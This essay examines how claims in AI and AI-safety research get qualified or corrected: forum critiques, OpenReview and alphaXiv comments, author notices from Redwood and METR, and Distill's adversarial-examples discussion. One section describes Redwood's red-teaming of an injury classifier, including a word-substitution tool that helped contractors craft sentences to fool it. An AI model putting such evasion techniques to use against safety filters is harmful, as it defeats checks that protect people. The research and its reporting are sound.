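In December 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published a mathematical account of very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The simplest transformer they studied in detail has a single layer of attention heads. They described it as a collection of rules about pairs of neighbouring words, plus "skip-trigrams", which are rules about three words with a gap after the first. For example, if "Paris" appeared earlier and the current word is "in", "France" becomes more likely to come next. They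 wrote that one could read these rules directly from the model's weights, without running it.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety lab, disputed this in a LessWrong post in early 2023. He gave an example with only four possible texts:

| First letter | Second letter | Third letter | Next letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | Q | T |
| A | D | Q | F |
| B | C | Q | F |
| B | D | Q | T |

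Skip-trigrams can't predict the last letter. Each earlier letter adds a fixed amount to the score for T over F, whatever the other letters are. Call these amounts *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. To get the first and last rows right, *a* + *c* and *b* + *d* both have to be positive, so all four must add up to more than zero. To get the middle rows right, *a* + *d* and *b* + *c* have to be negative, so the same four must add up to less than zero. (Q adds the same amount in every row, which doesn't help.)

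Two attention heads can do this because each head's attention weights always add up to 1, so attending to one letter takes attention away from the rest. If B is present, the first head gives it nearly all its attention and adds nothing to the prediction. If B is absent, the head attends to the second letter and pushes the prediction towards T if that letter is C, or F if it is D. The other head works the same way with A instead of B, but pushes towards F for C and T for D. The first head's response to C therefore depends on whether B is present, which no table of separate rules can express.

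One of the paper's authors replied under the post that he thought of this as competition between skip-trigrams, like one protein blocking another from binding. He had known about the competition but hadn't realised it could produce this behaviour. He also thought Shlegeris had read a stronger claim into the paper than its authors intended, because "independent" referred to the heads, not the rules. He promised to update the paper with a link to the example and some other corrections, including one for a bug in his own code.

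They disagreed mainly about what it takes to understand a model from its weights. Shlegeris argued that an entry in the table isn't understandable if its effect depends on the other entries and on the text the model is given. The paper's author thought the table was still the right description, as long as readers remember that entries can block each other. The counterexample settles the mathematical question but doesn't show how well skip-trigrams describe a model trained on real text. Some participants in a Redwood research programme studied that, and Shlegeris described the match they found as fair but not excellent.

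The claim came up again in mid-2024, when Nanda (2024) put the Anthropic paper at the top of his recommendations in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*. Shlegeris commented that readers should know the skip-trigram claim was wrong, and that many people believed a stronger version of the paper's idea about "induction heads" (attention heads that continue a repeated pattern) than the evidence supported. He added in brackets that he found many of its other claims dubious too, such as its treatment of a model as a sum of separate paths from input to output. He said he had never written this up and probably never would.

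Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, called this a fair point and said he would add it to the list. He defended the recommendation, saying the paper teaches useful ways of thinking about transformers, even if it overclaims about how fully one can understand tiny ones. Shlegeris agreed that the idealised induction head was worth studying, but thought people should know that real heads mostly do other things.

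The entry in Nanda's list now has a line headed "Caveats (h/t Buck)", which identifies the commenter. In it, Nanda warns that the paper "somewhat overstates" how fully researchers can understand such models, and directs readers to critiques. The warning is well placed, since many newcomers use the list to decide what to read, but it doesn't appear on the paper itself.

The skip-trigram claim stood for a little over a year, from December 2021 until Shlegeris's post in early 2023. His comment on the list came at least two and a half years after the paper, but it may still be the first public qualification of the claim about paths. That qualification is half a sentence with a one-clause reason. Using only the comment to date the corrections would more than double the lag for skip-trigrams, while the post does not cover the doubts about paths.

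Nanda later reviewed his own list, after what he described as a year and a half of progress in the field. He was pleased with it but wrote that it "direly needs an update" and that his views on interpretability had changed. He said experienced researchers are usually too busy to keep such guides current. The list above his comment still recommends gated autoencoders "where possible".

### Critiques that get a post of their own

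A comment suits a single mistake, but a critic with a longer argument, or one about several pieces of work, usually writes a separate post, as Shlegeris did in 2023. At the end of March that year, a group writing under a pseudonym published a critique of Redwood itself on the EA Forum and LessWrong. The group had sent Redwood a draft and made some changes in response before publishing. Sharing a draft first is fair to the organisation, but it lengthens the time between when a critic finds a problem and when the claim is publicly qualified.

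Much of the post was about management and funding. The group counted just over $21 million in grants, about two-thirds of it for Redwood's own work, and thought the output was disappointing for the money. Its main scientific criticism was of a project to train a text classifier that would never miss a description of somebody getting hurt, even when people deliberately tried to fool it. Redwood had already admitted, in a notice on its own post, that the classifier had fallen well short. The critics added that Redwood should have expected this, because hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend models against such attacks, mostly in vain, and Redwood had picked an especially hard version of the problem. They thought a proper literature search would have saved considerable time and money.

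Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, answered that one could tell the same story about any ambitious project that failed. People had advised him against many of his own most successful projects, and if those had failed, they would have looked like predictable failures too. He did agree that Redwood had been slow to drop approaches that weren't working, and in one case had spent weeks stuck on what turned out to be a standard problem.

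The critics replied that they hadn't meant to fault the choice of problem, and changed the section to make this clear. Some of them also said Steinhardt's comment had raised their opinion of Shlegeris as a researcher. Their dated log shows that they began correcting the critique within hours, making several edits on the first day and more over the next four, including one prompted by a reader's comment.

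Few critique posts get this much attention. On 19 December 2025, maddi published *Response to Introspective Awareness research*, a nine-minute read, on LessWrong. LessWrong's listing shows it with 6 points and no comments. An essay posted the same day about which period of history was best has 62 points and 16 comments. The lack of comments on maddi's post is hard to interpret, because readers may have found the response unconvincing, agreed and had nothing to add, or never opened it.

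### Good readers, but no index

The best threads check research very well. Four of the gated autoencoder paper's eight authors answered questions, some of them from competitors working on the same problem. Marks found an algebra mistake that all eight authors had missed, and they fixed it without any dispute over whose fault it was. A journal probably couldn't have arranged a better review and would almost certainly have taken longer.

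But the discussion stays on the forum, under a post about the paper, and arXiv doesn't link to it. The team presented the paper at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024 under a new title, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, so a search for that title may also miss the thread. Redwood's critics complained that machine learning researchers outside the safety community rarely read or cite the Alignment Forum.

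The forums also rely on people who have other work to do. Nobody assigns reviewers to posts, and critics get no publication for a comment. Shlegeris had enough objections to a well-known paper to call much of it dubious, but he had not written most of them down. The author who answered him in 2023 ended one exchange by saying that he would rather continue the discussion in future papers. The group that criticised Redwood had heard that some of Redwood's leaders believed papers from other safety organisations, including Anthropic, made false claims. This is hearsay, but it fits with Shlegeris's remark. For at least some weak claims, the delay before correction may depend less on how long experts take to see the problem than on whether any of them has time to explain it.

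## Public comments attached to papers: OpenReview, PubPeer and alphaXiv

Marks corrected the gated autoencoder paper on a forum, and someone who found the paper on arXiv would have had no reason to look there. A comment section on the arXiv page would solve this, but arXiv has decided not to have one. Several other websites let readers comment on papers, and how many people see a comment depends a lot on which site the critic picks.

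### Why arXiv doesn't host comments

arXiv considered adding comments and numerical ratings in the 1990s, when it was only a few years old. Ginsparg recalls that users clearly wanted it to stick to distributing papers. Moderation was another problem. So many researchers already relied on the site that someone would have had to police contentious comments, and arXiv could only cope with its growth by automating as much as possible. In 2017 he still thought that discussion belonged on separate sites.

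arXiv did try a compromise in the mid-2000s, when blogs became popular. A "trackback" is a link from a paper's arXiv page to a blog post about the paper. Bloggers moderate the discussion on their own blogs, and arXiv only has to show the links. A critic without a blog can still post a formal reply to arXiv as a paper, or email the authors, which leaves no public trace.

Ginsparg thought a 2016 user survey had reinforced users' opposition to comments on the main site, though the multiple-choice results, at least, look more mixed.

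Rieger, Steinhart and Cooper (2016), who ran the survey for Cornell University Library, received 36,000 responses. A feature for commenting on papers was important or very important to 35% of users, while 34% called it unimportant or thought arXiv shouldn't offer it. Opposition was clearer in the written answers, some of which were strongly negative, but fewer than one in ten respondents answered any given written question. Even people who liked the idea often attached conditions, and a common worry was that comments would become a free-for-all without moderators and verified accounts.

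Izabella Laba, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, objected for a different reason. She argued that people respond to a blog post very differently depending on whether a man or a woman wrote it, even leaving out the obvious trolls, and that comments on arXiv would bring this bias into professional evaluations (UBC News, *Reboot of legendary physics site could shape open science*, 2016).

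It is also possible that hardly anyone would comment. In 2013, PubMed opened a comment service, PubMed Commons, to anyone who had written a paper in its database. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Stop Commenting Already* (2017), about 6,400 of PubMed's 27 million articles had comments by April 2017, or roughly one in 4,200. At that rate, perhaps one of the 2,328 safety papers accepted by the three big machine learning conferences since 2019 would have a comment. This estimate is probably too low, since most of PubMed's articles were already years old when commenting began.

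Other services avoid some of these problems. Since January 2025, a panel beside each abstract on bioRxiv has shown how many comments, reviews and automated analyses the preprint has, so people who read only the abstract can see that they exist. SciPost, a publishing site that began in physics, will open a comment page for any arXiv preprint if a registered contributor asks for one and an editor approves. Only registered contributors can comment, and the authors can reply. This deals with the moderation problem, but the comments are on SciPost, so readers still have to know to look there.

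### OpenReview and two disputed papers

Many machine learning conferences handle their submissions on OpenReview, a website where a paper's page can hold the reviews, the authors' replies and the conference's decision. ICLR also lets other researchers comment publicly during the review process. Schaeffer and colleagues call this the closest thing the largest conferences have to an official way of publicising a mistake alongside the paper. They consider it inadequate because few people see the comments, no independent expert checks them, and they carry little weight. In both of their examples, which date from December 2024, the critic signed the comment.

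The first concerned *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, 2024), an ICLR 2025 submission posted on arXiv in October 2024. Models normally make fewer errors as they get more training data. The paper analysed a simplified mathematical setting and concluded that even a very small share of synthetic data can make larger and larger training sets stop helping.

Rylan Schaeffer, then a PhD student at Stanford, commented that the submission had intentionally left out earlier work that contradicted it. By his and his colleagues' account, the area chair (the person who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision) rejected the paper but was overruled, and ICLR made it a "spotlight". Schaeffer is not a neutral source, since he co-wrote the missing paper.

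*Almost rejected ICLR paper for "citation omission"*, a forum post by a user called root, relays the authors' side from an April 2025 news report. According to the post, all the reviewers liked the paper, and the area chair recommended rejecting it only because of the missing citation. The authors protested, and ICLR investigated and sided with the reviewers. The authors also argued that Schaeffer's paper used the wrong definition of model collapse, and that its theorem was a slight variation on their own earlier work.

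The same experiment can count as collapse under one definition but not the other. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model trained on plenty of real data makes errors 2% of the time, while one trained partly on synthetic data never gets below 4%, however much data it has. This is collapse by the paper's definition, because the synthetic data made performance much worse. Now suppose researchers train a second model partly on the first one's output, a third partly on the second's, and so on, and the error rate stays near 4% each time. This is not collapse by Schaeffer's definition, because the models aren't getting worse from one generation to the next.

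So the comment may not have corrected anything. Whether the missing paper contradicts *Strong Model Collapse* depends partly on which definition one prefers, and ICLR's decision to accept *Strong Model Collapse* didn't settle that. A study of correction lags could still count the comment as a public qualification, made two to three months after the preprint. The comment's title ends in "(part 2)", though, so there was presumably an earlier comment.

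The latest arXiv version of *Strong Model Collapse* is from 8 October 2024, before the comment, and its abstract gives 1% as an example of how little synthetic data can cause collapse. In the abstract published at ICLR, the figure is one in 1,000, which is a stronger claim. Someone who reads the paper only on arXiv therefore sees neither the objection nor the stronger claim.

The other comment was about credit. *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining* (2024), a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS, introduced Rho-1, a language model trained selectively on the words and word pieces in its training text that were scored as useful. Andreas Kirsch posted an OpenReview comment titled "Important Prior Work Attribution: RhoLoss and Rho-1". Kirsch had helped develop RhoLoss, an earlier method for choosing training examples.

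A complaint like this can weaken a paper's claim to be new without casting doubt on its results. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the comment as an example of low visibility but don't describe any outcome. But the conference track they propose for critiques would reject submissions that, like Kirsch's comment, only contest attribution.

The timing may explain why the first comment had at least a temporary effect. ICLR had not yet decided on *Strong Model Collapse*, and the area chair, who had to make a recommendation, apparently took the same complaint seriously. NeurIPS had accepted the Rho-1 paper months before Kirsch commented, so nobody at the conference still had a decision to make. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the big conferences can't compel authors to withdraw a paper after acceptance.

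### PubPeer

Since 2012, PubPeer has let readers comment on papers published in any journal, and it also covers arXiv preprints. Critics can sign their comments or stay anonymous. Anonymity lets a doctoral student question a senior professor's work without risking a job, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a critic is a rival. PubPeer tries to notify authors by email. Its browser extension alerts people when a paper they are looking at has comments, but an arXiv reader who hasn't installed it won't see the comments.

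A PubPeer comment on a preprint can only persuade the authors or warn readers who happen to find it. If the paper is in a journal, the comment may also reach an editor who can act on it.

### alphaXiv

alphaXiv is a separate site built around arXiv's papers. A reader replaces "arXiv" with "alphaXiv" in a paper's web address, and the paper opens with a discussion beside it. Readers can highlight a passage and comment on it directly, which is handy for something like a wrong formula. Two Stanford undergraduates, Rehaan Ahmad and Raj Palleti, started the site because they had questions about papers and assumed other people did too. Ahmad told IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaXiv Wants to Be the Public Square for Scientific Discourse* (2025) that people find mistakes in papers there, and that he was seeing more productive discussions with authors.

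alphaXiv lets anyone comment on any arXiv paper, according to *Working with alphaXiv*, a post by Lapis Labs, a student research group that was helping to develop a reviewer programme for the site. The blogger telescoper (2024), in *Introducing alphaXiv*, liked the idea in principle but worried that the comments didn't seem to be moderated, a job arXiv had decided it couldn't take on.

alphaXiv has had support from arXivLabs, a scheme under which outside groups add features to arXiv through tabs at the bottom of a paper's page. This gives alphaXiv a better connection to arXiv than a forum has, but a tab at the bottom of the page is much easier to miss than bioRxiv's panel beside the abstract.

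Comments have also become a smaller part of what alphaXiv offers. Ahmad said that computer science readers mostly wanted to see which papers were trending, while physicists were more interested in discussion. That would make the site less useful for correcting AI papers than its origins suggest. The Brown Institute's *Magic Grant ‘alphaXiv’ Raises $7M Seed Round* describes how it grew from an idea about comments into a platform for finding and reading research, where users can ask an AI chat about a paper or turn the paper into a blog-style summary. The description of alphaXiv's browser extension, updated in October 2025, covers chat, summaries and bookmarks.

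In November 2025, alphaXiv announced that it had reached "millions of users" since its public launch in 2024. This counts people who used any part of the site, so it doesn't show how many read or write comments. AI agents also read papers through the site. Anthropic's page on *alphaXiv* lists six tools that agents can use to search for papers, read them and look at their code, and none has a name that suggests it retrieves comments. An agent that reads only the paper will pass on its weak claims, even if somebody has refuted them in a comment.

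### When nobody has to respond

Some authors have a duty to respond, though they owe it to their university and not to an editor. Brown University tells its researchers, in *Author Responsibilities for Preprints and Post-Publication Review*, to assess any concerns people raise about their preprints as well as their published papers. A policy like this doesn't cover independent researchers or company staff, who write much of the work in AI safety.

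Ginsparg is fairly optimistic about authors who are under no such obligation. He says they typically correct the latest arXiv version right away, because many people read it and they don't want to mislead those readers. The gated autoencoder team did roughly this within about a week, but Marks had found an algebra mistake that anybody could check. Authors who think a critic is wrong can leave their paper as it is. Schaeffer and colleagues complain that authors can dismiss informal criticism until people lose interest, since the paper has passed peer review and the criticism hasn't.

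A critic whose comment has no effect can turn it into a paper. In March 2025, about three months after his comment on OpenReview, Schaeffer and three colleagues posted *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* on arXiv. Other researchers can find it in the same searches that turn up *Strong Model Collapse*, and are more likely to cite it than a comment. But it also took much more work than the comment, and many critics won't do that work for a single mistake.

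Comments probably help more while someone still has a decision to make about the paper. If the student in the invented probe example had reported the duplicated questions on OpenReview while a conference was reviewing the paper, the area chair could have asked the authors to explain the duplicates before recommending acceptance. After acceptance, the student would have to rely on the authors to change the number.

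## Authors' own notices on research posts

Critics can comment on a paper, but usually only its authors can add a warning to the paper itself. If it is posted on a forum or company page, they can do this in a minute, without anyone's approval. Redwood Research added such a warning in 2022, after deciding that it had made one of its projects sound too successful.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood wanted to train a system never to make one particular kind of mistake. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) gave their system three sentences of fan fiction and had it write a fourth in which nobody got hurt. Injuries were an arbitrary stand-in for the catastrophes that an advanced AI must never cause. One language model proposed sentences, and a smaller model, the classifier, estimated how likely each was to contain an injury. The system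 drew new sentences until the classifier accepted one.

In adversarial training, people search for inputs that a model gets wrong, and researchers then train the model on those inputs. Redwood's contractors first wrote such examples by hand. Later they had a tool that suggested replacements for any word they clicked on, listing first the ones that would most lower the classifier's score.

According to the abstract in the arXiv version of 4 May 2022, filtering cut the rate of unsafe sentences from about 2.4% to 0.003%, and adversarial training "significantly increased robustness" to the attacks used in training. The classifier that reached 0.003% had not been adversarially trained. It reached that rate because the team set it to reject anything even slightly suspicious, which meant rejecting at least a third of the proposed sentences. Adversarial training made no measurable difference to this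 rate. On a test set of about 100,000 sentences, the best classifier missed two injuries and the worst missed three.

The training made the classifier harder to fool on purpose, but Redwood had hoped for one that nobody could break. Contractors using the tool needed an average of 13 minutes to produce an example that fooled the original classifier, and 26 minutes for the fully trained one.

In its summary on LessWrong, Redwood described the work as progress towards techniques that might make deceptive AI much less likely. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, asked in a comment whether the project had worked. He had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, and suspected that the first doubling was the easiest. A member of the team replied that they had hoped for more too, and wished the post had said more about this. The team member also guessed that a person without the tool would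 need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure, though nobody had tried this on the final classifier.

### The update

On 17 September 2022, Redwood published a second post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, wrote it under the username dmz. He said that the project had fallen "well short" of its target, that the first post's tone had been too positive, and that Redwood regretted giving a misleading impression.

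The paper had already reported some of the bad news, but in more favorable terms. Its abstract said that adversarial training had worked "without affecting in-distribution performance", meaning performance on ordinary sentences from the same source. That wording makes the result sound like the absence of a side effect. The update presented the same finding as a disappointment, saying that adversarial training had not reduced the random failure rate.

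The team also reported new results from testing the classifier at a threshold of 0.5, where it rejects a sentence only if it rates an injury as more likely than not. It accepted more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples in the validation set (examples held back from training), although people had labelled 79% of the corresponding training examples as injurious. So the classifier had learned very little from the roughly 6,000 adversarial examples, and the very cautious threshold had partly hidden this. Ziegler thought the models were too small to learn much from so few examples.

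Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, also used the tool to look for worse failures than the contractors had found. In about 40 minutes he had an example that described a blatant injury, but the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.1%. Thomas could write the last sentence of the example himself, so the story generator might never have produced it. But Redwood had let its contractors write last sentences too, because it wanted the classifier to withstand a deliberate attack.

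Ziegler doubted even the measured gains in robustness. He suspected that much of them came from the classifier recognising the style of the attacks and flagging text in that style more readily. The team had updated the model only once while contractors were using the final tool, so the contractors could repeat tricks that worked. The contractors had also been told to push the classifier's score as low as possible, which led them to write borderline injuries instead of obvious ones. Because of these choices, he didn't think the project had shown that adversarial training fails, either.

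Redwood put a notice at the top of the first post saying that the post's tone was "overly positive" given the "somewhat weak results" and linking to the update. In a second notice, further down, Redwood says it no longer completely stands by a group of claims about how to design such projects.

The notice came 136 days after the arXiv version of 4 May. The first public qualification came sooner, in Habryka's comment questioning the result. Ziegler also mentions that he discussed the project's takeaways on a podcast, and AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) came out on 21 August, 27 days before the notice. Listeners may therefore have heard some of what the notice says before readers of the post did.

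### What changed on arXiv

Redwood revised the paper as well. In the May version, Ziegler and colleagues had reported, based on an informal experiment, that the tool made contractors ten times faster at producing adversarial examples. They then ran a proper comparison. Without the tool, contractors took 20 minutes to break the original classifier and 44 minutes to break the fully trained one. With it, they took 13 and 26 minutes, which is about 1.5 to 1.7 times faster. Ziegler rounds this to a doubling in the post and guesses that the tool helps more with blatant failures.

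In the abstract they published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2022, Ziegler and colleagues no longer called the gain in robustness significant, and they left out the fall from 2.4% to 0.003%. They reported instead that adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed, both with and without the tool. This is a much better guide to what the project achieved. But the abstract doesn't mention that it replaces a stronger one, so a reader of the May version would have to compare the two to notice the change.

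### A modelling mistake at METR

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, keeps a page of results that it updates as new models come out. The main figure for each model is its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

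*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = ½, so *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*.

Until 3 March 2026, the program penalised large values of β, as METR (2026) later explained, when it should only have chosen the *h* and β that fitted the results best. The penalty made every curve a little too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the model's time horizon is longer. If a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks, its time horizon is 9 hours when β is 1, but almost 16 hours when β is 0.8 and the curve still passes through the same point.

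The real effect was smaller. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, which fell from about 14.5 hours to just under 12.

It is unclear how long this mistake lasted. METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February, so the most affected figure was up for 11 days. But METR introduced the method in March 2025, and if the penalty was there from the start, the mistake stood for almost a year. Its effect was smaller in the early months because the models were weaker.

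METR recorded the correction in a dated log at the foot of its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In the entry for 3 March, METR says that it corrected a regularization mistake (regularization is the technical name for such a penalty). It doesn't say there how large the effect was, but the separate post of 20 March does give the size.

That post's author also reasoned that one clear mistake might mean there were others, and tried a range of different analyses. In one, the author counted Opus 4.6's few odd failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. Although this improved the model's record, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to flatten out to allow for those failures. In another analysis, leaving out the tasks METR has made public lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR's stated confidence intervals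 often extend to a factor of two in either direction, so the mistake was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already declared. METR (2026) had also published a note on the limits of the measure in January, before it announced the mistake.

### A productivity result that went out of date

METR's other well-known case involved no mistake. In July 2025, it reported an experiment in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when allowed to use AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster. A month later, METR (2025) explained that it had worried that readers would overstate the result and conclude that AI tools were generally useless, especially since its own time-horizon research pointed the other way.

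METR started a larger experiment in August 2025. In February 2026, it announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the new data gave an unreliable signal. Some developers had become unwilling to do tasks without AI and wouldn't take part, which probably removed the people AI helped most. For developers returning from the first study, METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For new recruits, the estimate was a 4% cut, and the interval also included zero. METR still thought it likely that developers were getting more of a speed-up in early 2026 than a year before.

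METR's notice came about seven and a half months after the first result. It leaves the original experiment intact but qualifies the general claim that AI slows experienced developers down. METR learned that the claim needed qualifying from its own follow-up and from what participants told it.

*METR's developer productivity research*, a blog post from April 2026, complains that people were presenting the February update as proof of an 18% productivity boost, and points out that METR had called the data too compromised for that. METR's wording probably added to the confusion, since it described the result as "a speedup of -18%", which literally means a slowdown. Another blogger, who remembered the first study as having been "all over the place", wrote in *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower with coding agents* that they had only just found the February update.

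### Notices, silent edits and separate posts

Readers see a notice at the top of a post, like Redwood's, just before they read the claim. People who copy the post also tend to keep the notice. TYPE III AUDIO's narration of Redwood's first post, made for an AI safety course, opens with it. A line in a log at the foot of a page, like METR's, is easier to miss or leave out.

Some notices give little detail, though. In an undated notice, Redwood says that the tone was wrong but not which claims to discount. TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a 6% speed-up overall. The post opens with the line "Fixed exponentiation of estimated parameters." A statistician can guess what went wrong, but anyone who noted down a number from the earlier version would have to check it again.

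A silent edit gives new readers the right number without making them read about the wrong one, but it doesn't alert people who read or cited the old version. It can also be unfair to critics, because a comment that quotes a deleted sentence looks like an attack on something the authors never said. Anyone measuring correction lags has to find an old copy to know that a correction took place. The gated autoencoder paper corrected its formula on arXiv without mentioning the error, though the forum thread still records it.

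A new post gives authors room to explain what went wrong, as Ziegler did. But unless they link to it from the old post, a reader who finds the old post through a search engine sees only the original claim. LessWrong would have automatically added Redwood's update to the "Mentioned in" list under the first post, but few people would guess from the title, "Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project", that it corrects the first post. Company websites usually don't have such a list. Redwood used both a notice and a new post, which seems clearly better than either alone.

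### What authors gain and lose

LessWrong users seem to have responded well to Redwood's correction. The update has 143 points, about the same as the first post's 142. One commenter thought Ziegler was now being too hard on the project. When users later reviewed the posts of 2022, Habryka wrote under the update that it had made him hopeful about a culture in which people who overstate something can say "oops", learn and move on. He thought Redwood had changed its behavior and had not made a similar error since. Habryka isn't impartial, since he had given feedback on a draft of the update, but he had also been one of the first to question the result.

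Admitting the failure also gave Redwood's critics more to quote than silence would have. The anonymous critique of March 2023 could start from a failure that Redwood had already acknowledged. The admission was probably also easier because Redwood was about to move on to simpler tasks and no longer needed anyone to believe in this classifier.

METR apparently regards corrections as part of its output, since it listed "a modelling error correction" among its publications in a progress report, next to its research notes (METR, 2026). That makes sense for a group whose main product is measurements that other people have to trust, whereas a doctoral student with one well-known paper has much more to lose from correcting it.

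Research on other sciences suggests that authors may overestimate the damage. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) compared earlier papers by scientists who had a paper retracted with closely matched papers by others. After a retraction, citations to the earlier work fell by an average of 6.9% a year. There was no such loss when the authors had reported the error themselves. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of self-reporting, because most people who report their own errors have made honest mistakes, while the other group includes people who committed fraud. It also concerns formal journal retractions, which are much more serious than a note on a blog post.

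Even so, most authors who change their minds seem not to say so publicly. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer et al., 2021) collected statements from 13 psychology researchers about why they had lost confidence in one of their own published findings, and surveyed scientists in several fields about the same experience. The experience was common but rarely became part of the public record. If safety researchers are similar, the known notices are a small and unusually candid sample, and the lags measured from them are weak evidence about authors who stopped believing a claim and never mentioned it.

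## Errata, research updates and invited comments at Distill and the Transformer Circuits Thread

Redwood and METR each had to decide where to put a correction and how prominent to make it. A publication can settle this in advance by giving comments and corrections a regular place beside the original. Distill, an online machine learning journal founded in 2017, tried this. Anthropic's interpretability team later borrowed some of Distill's ideas for the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where the team publishes its research.

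### Distill's public record

Distill keeps the source of its articles on GitHub, a site that stores files with a dated record of every change, so readers can see which words changed and when. The footer of its articles asks anyone who spots a mistake to open a GitHub issue, which is a public, dated report. These records are much more useful for measuring correction lags than an unexplained new version on arXiv. They probably do less for ordinary readers, who have little reason to look at an article's files.

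### A paper and six comments

In 2019, Distill also organised a discussion of a paper it hadn't published. The paper was about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. For instance, a change too faint for a person to notice can make a network label a dog as a plane. Many researchers regarded these errors as a kind of bug that better training might remove.

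In May 2019, six researchers at MIT posted "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" on arXiv. By "features" they meant patterns in the data that help to predict the right label, not the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Robust features survive small changes to an image, while a small change can flip non-robust ones. The researchers argued that networks rely on non-robust features, and that this is why tiny changes fool them.

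Their main evidence came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. They altered each training image until a network classified it as a different class, then gave it that class as its label. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. But networks trained on it did far better than chance on ordinary test images with correct labels, so the alterations must have contained information that helps to identify the real classes.

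On 6 August 2019, about three months after the paper came out, Distill published six comments on it, with the authors' reply under each one. Two of the comments tested the central claim with new experiments.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the alterations might also carry faint traces of robust features. The reply gives a simple example of how this could happen. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an alteration can move it by at most 0.1. The feature is robust, because no alteration can change its sign. If the labels are random, the feature is at first uncorrelated with them. But the alteration moves each image towards its new label, so cats labelled "cat" now score 1.1 and cats labelled "dog" score 0.9. Averaged over all the images, the feature multiplied by the label (1 for "cat", −1 for "dog") is now 0.1 instead of 0, which is enough for a network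 to learn from.

The MIT team had made two versions of its training set. In one it chose the new labels at random, and in the other it gave every image the label of the next class in the list. The leak can't help in the second version, because every cat is labeled "dog" but still scores 0.9 on this feature. A network that relies on the feature will therefore learn to swap cats and dogs.

Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. After training on the random version, it scored 23.5% on ordinary test images, compared with 88% for the full network. Goh described this as a weak lower bound, since more complicated robust features might account for more. But guessing among ten classes gives 10%, so only 13.5 of the 23.5 points are evidence of a leak. After training on the second version, the classifier scored 6.8%, worse than guessing, as the cats and dogs would suggest.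 The full network had scored 44%, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly accounted for most of that, which was the paper's claim. The comment therefore weakened the paper's experiment with the random version and strengthened the one with the second version.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make adversarial examples that contain no useful features at all. The usual method nudges an image repeatedly in whatever direction makes the network favour the target class. To pass a dog off as a plane, this might include making the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and the blue is then a real clue about planes. Nakkiran added a condition to prevent this. The altered image had to fool the original network while ten other networks, trained separately on the same task, still recognised it correctly. Each nudge reduced the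 sum

*L*(*f*, *x*, target class) + average of *L*(*f*ᵢ, *x*, true class)

where *L* measures a network's error on the altered image *x*, *f* is the network under attack and the *f*ᵢ are the ten others.

| Method, and what it limits | Fools the original network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy on ordinary images after training on the altered ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method, change to each pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
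| Nakkiran's method, change to each pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Usual method, total change | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's method, total change | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

Nakkiran's images fooled the original network almost every time but rarely fooled a new one. Networks trained on them learned the wrong labels as given and assigned the shifted label to 71% to 76% of the test images.

In another experiment, Nakkiran trained a network to tell all-white images from all-black ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule for this task withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. But once the network fitted nearly all of its 10,000 training images, including the mislabelled ones, changes of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image. Stopping the training early gave a robust network. The weakness came from memorising wrong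 labels, since the images had no fragile patterns to exploit.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered all six comments in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs, thanked Nakkiran for pointing out that this was a natural misunderstanding, and promised to make the point explicit in the paper. They maintained that fixing bugs won't get rid of adversarial examples as long as some of them come from useful features. They also found that Nakkiran's images fitted a trend in their own data, in which alterations that fool fewer new networks also teach a new network less.

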